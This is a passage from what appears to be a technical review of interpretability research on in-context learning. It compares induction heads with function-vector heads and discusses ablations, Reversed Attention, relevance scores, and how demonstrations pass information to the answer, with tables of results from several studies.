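Removing 3% of the heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 51.5% on repetition and 69.4% on word pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The effect was similar on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of induction heads eliminated 63.8% of the gain from demonstrations, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

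The exclusion test offers a better explanation for this conflict than the choice of metric does. Crosbie and Shutova didn't spare FV heads, so some of the heads they removed may also have been FV heads. The choice of metric can't explain the conflict, because they measured few-shot accuracy directly.

The knockout blocks only the induction pattern, but that doesn't settle the objection. A colon precedes every label in these prompts, so for the final colon, the tokens that followed similar tokens are the demonstration labels. Blocking the pattern therefore stops the head from reading any of those labels at the final position. The same knockout would disable an FV head, which also reads mostly from the labels. The experiment is good evidence that these heads need to read earlier labels, but it doesn't show whether they copy a label or infer the task from it.

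The results may also disagree because the tasks differ. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks use relations that models know from training, such as capitals and translations, whereas the labels "Foo" and "Bar" have no meaning until the prompt defines them. Running the exclusion test on Crosbie and Shutova's models and tasks would show how much of the damage came from FV heads.

Two studies suggest that the kinds of head are not sharply distinct. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates task recognition (recognising what kind of answer the prompt calls for) from task learning (learning which answer goes with which input). Induction heads overlap strongly with task-recognition heads and much less with task-learning heads. On this account, removing induction heads hurts accuracy because it also removes task-recognition heads. *Function Induction and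 Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high. Path patching identified heads connected much like induction heads, but they pass on the function "add one" rather than a token to copy.

Training may also change how much a model relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with one that was deepened during training by duplicating layers and one that applies a shared block of layers twice. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, although FV heads remained important.

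Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction directly. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others with short snippets of repeated random tokens added, using the same amount of compute. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier, but few-shot accuracy on tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection didn't improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best.

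They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in few-shot accuracy on those tasks:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With repeated snippets: induction heads removed | With repeated snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
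| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on copying depended less on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that this training created several redundant heads that could replace one another. A strong attention pattern is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on the head. Induction heads mattered in all of these models, but the models are small and the ablations didn't spare FV heads, so this is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's results before they excluded FV heads. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17% improvement, which shows how noisy its figures are.

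### Do FV heads have an unfair advantage?

Yin and Steinhardt intervened on few-shot prompts both to choose the function vector (FV) heads and to test them. They chose induction heads by their attention patterns on random tokens. Even if both kinds of head were equally useful, the first method should find heads that score higher on the test.

To guard against this, they randomly divided the 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues into 26 for computing FV scores and 11 for measuring accuracy. They then added eight new tasks to the second group, bringing it to 19. No task served both purposes in the ablations.

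But many of the tasks are similar. The 37 tasks include translation from English into French, German and Spanish, choosing the first, middle or last item of a list, and several tasks that pick one kind of word out of a mixed list. A random split will often put similar tasks on both sides. Four of the eight new tasks are variations on existing ones. The other four, which test whether a model can keep track of which item belongs with which person or thing, come from a different source and are probably the cleanest test.

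All the tasks use prompts with ten demonstrations followed by a test item, so the split can rule out heads that only help with one task but not heads that only help with this format.

The FV score is a denoising test of single heads, whereas the ablations remove groups of heads from a working model. The two methods can disagree when heads are redundant, so their agreement isn't automatic. Ablating FV heads also affected the token-loss difference less than ablating induction heads did, so the FV score doesn't simply find heads that matter for everything.

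I expect the advantage to account for some but not all of the gap. A fairer comparison would also choose induction heads by intervention, for example by measuring how much removing each head harms the copying of repeated random tokens.

### Heads that work against the right answer

The FV score is an average, so it can hide heads that help in some cases and hurt in others. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for such heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four demonstrations that followed a hidden rule, such as "answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7". Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the demonstrations, which is related to the FV score but is a different test. Wang then used patching to sort these heads into "writers", which support the right answer,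 and "cancellers", which suppress it.

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In one case, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so ablating the whole group would have made these heads look irrelevant.

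The heads' roles also depend on the task. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when Wang moved the group to antonym prompts, but still suppressed the right answer on country-capital prompts. The FV score averages over tasks, so it would give such heads a middling score.

The models were not good at these tasks, though. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4% accuracy, and guessing gives about 50%. Cancellers might be less common or less harmful in models that have mastered the task.

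### Reversed Attention

Computing FV scores takes one patched run per head for every prompt. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, propose a gradient-based alternative that needs one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass starts from the loss on the right answer. Let $e_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the attention weight $a_i$ at one reading position. The Reversed Attention score for position $i$ is

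$$r_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(e_i - \sum_m a_m e_m\Big)$$

This is the slope of the loss with respect to the raw query-key product. Apart from the sign and the constant $\sqrt d$, it is the same as $a_i(v_i - y)$ in the one-head example. Katz and Wolf collect these values for every pair of positions into a map, then score each head by the size (norm) of its map, averaged over examples. In the one-head example, the size is $\sqrt{1.25^2 + 0.125^2 + 1.375^2}$, or about 1.86.

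Squaring removes the signs, so the score can't distinguish Wang's writer heads from the canceller heads. Softmax saturation can also bring the score close to zero for a head that attends almost entirely to one decisive token.

Katz and Wolf compared this with causal mediation by switching off every head in the model, then switching heads back on in the order each method ranked them. They plotted accuracy against the share of heads switched on and measured the area under the curve. A higher area means that the method put useful heads earlier. These are results for two tasks with five demonstrations:

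| Order of heads | GPT2-xl, capitals | GPT2-xl, past tense | Llama2-7B, capitals | Llama2-7B, past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Attention | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mediation, setting one head at a time to zero | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Mediation, patching in average outputs | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Attention norm, largest first | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Attention norm, smallest first | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
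| Last layer to first | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Random order | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The third row uses Todd and colleagues' method, with heads ranked in whichever direction scored higher. Katz and Wolf's main results use the version that sets heads to zero, which is the stronger baseline in most cases. Reversed Attention scored highest on most few-shot tasks with five or ten demonstrations. It scored lower than mediation with no demonstrations, and often with only one. On antonyms with one demonstration, for instance, GPT2-xl scored 0.07 with Reversed Attention and 0.15 with mediation.

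The table also shows that the test favors late heads. Switching on the last layers first beat random order by a wide margin in every column, although this order uses no information about the prompt. A late head can write to the output directly even if everything before it is off, but an early head has no use until later heads can read what it wrote. FV heads depend on later layers in this way, so the test puts them at a disadvantage. Removing them from a working model might still do the most damage, as Yin and Steinhardt found. The FV score may also work less well on Llama 2, where Yin and Steinhardt found unusually low scores.

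Surprisingly, switching on the heads with the smallest attention norms first in Llama2-7B matched Reversed Attention on capitals (0.58 against 0.56). Because attention weights add up to one, a head has a large norm when it puts nearly all its weight on a single token, often an attention sink. This order probably works because it leaves the idle heads until last. Reversed Attention therefore needs to beat this simple rule as well as mediation, and it beat both on past tense.

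Katz and Wolf also tested whether Reversed Attention maps could change the model's behaviour by averaging them over training examples and adding them to the attention weights on new prompts of the same length. On antonyms with one demonstration, GPT2-xl's accuracy rose from 18% to 56%, compared with 43% with ordinary attention maps. The maps therefore contain information about which positions a head should read for the task, whether or not they are useful for ranking heads.

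### Relevance scores in question answering

Relevance propagation can also rank heads. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) used AttnLRP to find the heads that models rely on when they answer a question from a document. For each head, the study summed the positive relevance of the head's output over all positions, once with a document that contradicted what the model had learned in training and once with no document. The heads whose total rose most with the document were "in-context" heads, which use the prompt, and those whose total fell most were "parametric" heads, which supply knowledge from training.

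In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 in-context heads chosen by relevance reduced the share of the reference answer that the model reproduced about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by attention weight. The in-context heads found on one dataset also mattered on another. These results are good evidence that relevance finds important heads more efficiently than attention does, at least for questions about documents.

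They then split the in-context heads into two groups by which tokens received relevance through the heads' attention weights. Task heads read the question, and retrieval heads read the answer in the document. To test the task heads, they recorded the outputs of 40 of them on a prompt with a question, then inserted those outputs into a prompt with a biography but no question. Llama-3.1-8B answered the missing question with a recall of 94.75%, compared with 18.00% for random heads. The task heads behave much like FV heads, although the task comes from an instruction instead of demonstrations.

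The task heads for question answering didn't make the models translate, but running the same procedure on translation prompts found 15 heads that did. Kahardipraja and colleagues didn't test few-shot prompts, where no single passage states the task, so it's still unknown whether relevance would pick out the same heads as the FV score.

Attention weights became useful again once the retrieval heads were known. Combining these heads' attention maps, with one fitted coefficient per head, helped locate the source of an answer in the document. The top-ranked token was right 97% of the time for Llama-3.1, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma 2. AttnLRP reached 98%, 99% and 96%, but it needs an extra backward pass for each answer.

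## How each demonstration's contribution reaches the answer

Kahardipraja and colleagues got good results from attention weights only after using relevance scores to select the right heads. The same approach can be applied to few-shot prompts by using mediation to identify the FV heads. Their attention weights then show which demonstrations they attend to. But information also passes between demonstrations in earlier layers, so tracing each one's contribution requires following those routes too.

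### Mixing first, then gathering

Bakalova and colleagues traced these routes in Gemma-2 2B by cutting connections between positions, replacing key and value vectors with those from a random-word prompt. Each cut affects only one receiving position. For example, if the connection from Tokyo to the final arrow is cut, all other positions still use Tokyo's original vectors.

Their restricted model, in which demonstrations can't read each other, fell far short of the intact one on two of the five tasks. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was:

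| Task | Intact model | No reading between demonstrations | Selected connections added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | not needed |
| Past tense of a verb | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |

Each task had only 100 test items, so gaps of a few points mean little. For capitals, the added connections run from each country to the next country and from each capital to the next capital. For capitalisation, each answer receives information from all the earlier answers. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, the restricted model did much better on capitals (78% and 80%) but even worse on capitalisation (16% and 34%).

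They also tested what information travels along each route. When the final position read answers from a different list of countries and capitals, accuracy stayed the same, so it takes the task from the demonstrations and not the particular words. Mismatched pairs such as "France → London" destroyed performance on four of the five tasks, but the model kept over 90% of its accuracy on the fifth, matching athletes to sports. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that random labels sometimes do little harm. The connections between demonstrations mostly carried the type of word. In the capitals task, replacing earlier countries with other countries along these connections did no harm, but replacing them with random words did.

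The mixing happens mostly in the lower half of the network and the gathering in the middle and upper layers. On each task, most of the ten heads with the highest FV scores took part in the gathering.

### Why an unambiguous line needs the ambiguous ones

Mixing matters more when some demonstrations fit two tasks. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten lines used verbs like "put", whose past tense is the same word, so "put → put" fits copying as well as past tense. The intact model answered 95% of these prompts correctly. The restricted model answered 56% correctly, and most of its mistakes were copies. Connecting neighbouring demonstrations raised this to 68%, and a larger set of connections, including some through the separators, raised it to 90%.

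To find out which lines depended on mixing ambiguous and unambiguous lines in one prompt, the experiment replaced the vectors that the final position read from one kind of line at a time. The replacements came from prompts in which every line was ambiguous or every line was unambiguous. Without any replacement, accuracy was 90%.

| Lines whose vectors they replaced | Replacements from all-ambiguous prompts | Replacements from all-unambiguous prompts |
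|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous lines | 90% | 94% |
| The three unambiguous lines | 2% | 46% |

The first row shows that whatever the ambiguous lines had taken in from the unambiguous ones made no difference. The 2% is also unsurprising, because that replacement left no clear evidence for the past tense. The 46% is more interesting, because those replacement lines showed the past tense as clearly as the originals but came from prompts without any ambiguous lines. An unambiguous line therefore seems to work properly only if it has taken in information about the ambiguous lines around it. The "vvv" line in the letter task is similar.

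The experiment replaced keys and values together, so the final position might have attended less to the replacement lines, or it might have attended to them as before but received less useful content from them.

### One task vector per demonstration

Wang and colleagues separated these two possibilities in three Gemma-2 models and three Llama 3 models. They first needed a way to measure what each demonstration contributes. Todd and colleagues had averaged the outputs of FV heads over many prompts, but Wang and colleagues computed a function vector for each prompt:

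1. Run the model on the prompt and add up the FV heads' outputs at the final position. Call the sum $v_{FV}$.
2. For each demonstration $i$, block the final position from reading any of the other demonstrations, so that it can read only $i$ and the test item. Add up the same heads' outputs to get $v_i$.
3. Find the weights $w_i$ that best satisfy

$$v_{FV} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

for a whole batch of prompts at once, so that the third demonstration, for instance, has the same weight in every prompt.

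With two demonstrations and vectors of only two numbers, a perfect fit might look like this:

```
v1 = (2, 1),  v2 = (1, 3),  full function vector = (1.4, 2.2)
0.4 × v1 + 0.6 × v2 = (0.8 + 0.6, 0.4 + 1.8) = (1.4, 2.2)
```

On Gemma-2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and a mean $R^2$ of at least 0.875. This match wasn't guaranteed, because the heads' attention weights depend on the whole prompt and could have changed unpredictably between prompts.

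Some of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild each function vector from a different prompt's demonstrations, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80. The fit collapsed when they scrambled the entries of the demonstrations' vectors. The evidence that each function vector is built from its own demonstrations is therefore the gap in $R^2$ between about 0.75 with another prompt's demonstrations and 0.875 or more with its own. That gap is real but smaller than the high overall fit implies.

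They also inserted the rebuilt vectors into prompts with no demonstrations. When the original prompt had three or five demonstrations, the rebuilt vector recovered most of the real vector's accuracy. With 20, they tested two tasks on two Gemma models and let the demonstrations attend to each other as usual. The rebuilt vector's accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.12 times that of the real one, although the geometric fit ($R^2$) fell as low as 0.69. The case with the lowest $R^2$ had the best accuracy ratio, so $R^2$ is an imperfect guide to whether a rebuilt vector works.

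The weights fitted for Gemma-2 2B with five demonstrations show how much each position in the prompt contributes. In the ambiguous past-tense prompts, only lines 2 and 4 were unambiguous.

| Task and condition | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, no mixing | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, with mixing | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
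| Ambiguous past tense, no mixing | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, with mixing | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Without mixing, the weights rise towards the end of the prompt, a pattern called recency bias. With mixing, the last line of the ambiguous prompt drops from the largest weight to roughly zero, and lines 2 and 4 then have the largest weights. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because demonstrations of the same task produce similar vectors, so the regression can move weight from one to another without losing much accuracy. The published table also gives the same five numbers for two unrelated conditions, which must be a copying error, but it doesn't affect the rows shown here.

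### What FV heads attend to

The attention weights of the FV heads follow a similar pattern. On ordinary prompts without mixing, later demonstrations get more attention. With mixing, most of this bias disappears in Gemma-2 2B when there are ten demonstrations. For capitals, the average position of the attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44, where equal attention to all ten demonstrations would give 5.5. Three of the other four ordinary tasks also ended close to 5.5, but English-to-French translation stayed at 5.91. With only three demonstrations, attention still leaned towards the end of the prompt.

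Wang and colleagues also measured how evenly the heads spread their attention, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. The heads scored above 0.99 on ordinary tasks with ten demonstrations. The weights are therefore almost no help in identifying which capital mattered most, which is reasonable if the lines are interchangeable.

Five tasks had ambiguous prompts, in which about a third of the demonstrations were unambiguous. In the past-tense task with ten demonstrations, the third, sixth and ninth were unambiguous. When demonstrations couldn't attend to each other, these three received 32% of the attention on the demonstrations, barely more than the 30% an equal split would give them. When demonstrations could attend to each other, the three received 61%, or about 20% each, while each ambiguous demonstration received less than 6%.

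Wang and colleagues proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer that has to tell two tasks apart, the best solution gives ambiguous lines no attention whenever an unambiguous line is present. But the real model gave ambiguous lines 39% of the attention.

They swapped keys to find out where the preference comes from, working without mixing and keeping the query vector at the final position fixed. They replaced the keys of each ambiguous line with those of an unambiguous line that had the same number of tokens and came from another prompt for the same task. Attention then depended mainly on position again. Giving the unambiguous lines the keys of ambiguous ones had a similar effect. Because the query never changed, the preference must depend on the demonstrations' keys.

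Part of this preference might be explained by a simpler cue, which is whether a line's answer differs from its input. In four of the five tasks, the ambiguous lines just repeat their input, as in "let → let", "menu → menu" or "Jupiter → Jupiter", so heads that favoured lines with a different answer would appear to be picking out informative ones. The fifth task, English to Japanese, helps test this because its ambiguous lines are translations that would also be correct in Chinese. Mixing concentrated attention much less on this task, where the evenness score with ten demonstrations fell by only 0.016, compared with 0.066 to 0.102 on the others. But the fitted weights for Japanese still moved strongly towards the unambiguous lines, so the copying cue can't be the whole explanation.

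### Where the heads look and what they read

Mixing could improve the function vector by changing how the heads divide their attention (through queries and keys) or what they read (through values). Wang and colleagues tested this with a two-by-two experiment like the one in the one-head example. They took the queries and keys from a run with or without mixing, independently took the values from either run, and measured how well each of the four resulting function vectors induced the task in a prompt without demonstrations. They then used Shapley averaging to divide the total gain from mixing between the query-key effect and the value effect.

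They ran this for every combination of model, task, number of demonstrations and (for ambiguous prompts) arrangement of the lines. They counted a contribution if it raised accuracy by at least 0.05:

| Prompts | Attention only | Content only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 | 180 |
| Ordinary | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 | 90 |

On ambiguous prompts, better-directed attention contributed in 146 of 180 cases and better content in 56. On ordinary prompts, neither reached the threshold in more than half of the cases. Changes in content made the function vector worse in some settings, which appear in the table as no contribution. The result suggests that Bakalova and colleagues' replacement lines failed mainly because their keys no longer stood out, but nobody has repeated that experiment with keys and values separated.

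Some of the credit that Shapley averaging gives to content or to attention may be due to their interaction, since better content helps little if the heads attend to the wrong line.

The query at the final position also depends on the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues computed this query from a prompt in which they had replaced either the demonstrations or the test item, then used it in the original prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations moved attention from the unambiguous lines to the ambiguous ones. Replacing the test item mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations and didn't much change how the heads divided it. The exception was capitalisation, where the test item did more to direct attention to the unambiguous lines.

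### Informative or similar to the test item?

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) gives a rival account of which demonstrations heads attend to. It studies sentence classification, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In this account, the model encodes each input text, merges that encoding into the label that follows it, then finds labels whose merged text resembles the test item and copies them. The heads would then attend to the demonstrations most similar to the test item rather than those that best show the task.

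Bakalova and colleagues tested for such a preference by replacing the keys or queries at the final step with those from other prompts for the same task. This should have disrupted the heads if they attended more to countries similar to Peru, but accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. On capitals with ten demonstrations, it went from 80% to 81% with either replacement.

The two accounts probably describe different kinds of task. In sentiment classification, a demonstration that resembles the test item often has the right label, so copying it works. In a capital-city task, "Japan → Tokyo" doesn't contain the capital of Peru, however similar the two countries are. Gao and Gao, who also studied classification with two labels, found about ninety heads that compare the test item's class with the class stored at each label. A large weight in a classification prompt may therefore mean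 that the demonstration belongs to the right class, while in a past-tense prompt it may mean that the demonstration shows the task clearly.

Cho and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for recency bias. They found that the model's encodings of two texts are more similar when the texts are close together in the prompt, even if the texts differ. A search by similarity would then favour the demonstrations nearest the test item.

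### Reading these weights as an attribution

The FV heads' attention weights look more useful than the average over all heads, which did poorly in Ye and colleagues' tests, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues report mean weights over 100 prompts, which don't show how often the heads would rank an unambiguous line first in a single prompt. Their prompts also contain several unambiguous lines, while Ye and colleagues hid one among as many as 99 others. Ranking the demonstrations in Ye and colleagues' prompts by FV-head attention would directly test whether the FV heads do better.

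Two other problems would remain even if the FV heads did well on that test.

Recency bias is strongest when the demonstrations give the heads little other information to use, and a correction for one model may not suit another. Other heads can also cancel the bias before it reaches the answer. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that the heads that read the labels favour recent ones, but that another 24 heads counteract the bias towards whichever label came last. Removing those 24 heads left the model biased towards the last label. Looking only at the reading heads would therefore overestimate the influence of recent demonstrations on the intact model's answer. The cancellation works on average, but order still matters in single prompts. Rearranging the demonstrations left the average margin between the right and wrong labels unchanged, but on half of the prompts it moved the margin by more than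 1 in log-probability, a factor of at least 2.7 in the odds.

**Borrowed information.** Because of the relay problem, a line's attention weight at the final position also reflects information the line has taken in from earlier lines, as does its vector $v_i$. In the ambiguous past-tense prompts, the weight on an unambiguous line depends partly on the ambiguous lines before it, which made its key stand out. The ambiguous lines get small weights, but removing them could still change how the model processes the rest.

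Comparing runs with and without mixing between demonstrations shows how much the mixing matters for a given task. Without it, the model loses only four points of accuracy on copying, so the weight on a demonstration represents that demonstration fairly well. On capitals, the model loses more than half its accuracy, so the weights should be read as describing positions, not demonstrations. Attributing the answer to individual demonstrations would then require path-specific effects, measured by swapping one demonstration at a time.

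### Beyond one-word answers

All of these results come from tasks with one-word or very short answers. The models have at most 27 billion parameters, except in Cho and colleagues' work on Llama 3 70B. Wang and colleagues study only what passes through 20 to 70 FV heads per model, so they can't rule out that demonstrations influence the answer in other ways. Bakalova and colleagues chose tasks on which Gemma-2 2B already did well, which makes the effects of cutting connections clear but leaves out tasks on which the model does poorly.

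Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, studied harder prompts. Each demonstration is a pair of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. They trained small models on these puzzles and used attention knockout to block the final position from reading the demonstrations in five neighbouring layers at a time. For Qwen3-1.7B, blocking the early layers made the correct grid more likely, while blocking layers after about layer 13 made it less likely. On this prompt, attention to the demonstrations in early layers would therefore be a misleading sign of support for the answer.

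This result is much weaker than those on word tasks because it comes from one selected prompt. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the demonstrations helped in the first and last layers instead. Nishat and colleagues present these tests as exploratory and don't claim a general mechanism. Because they blocked all the demonstrations together, the experiment shows at which depths the final position benefits from reading them, but not which demonstration revealed the rule.
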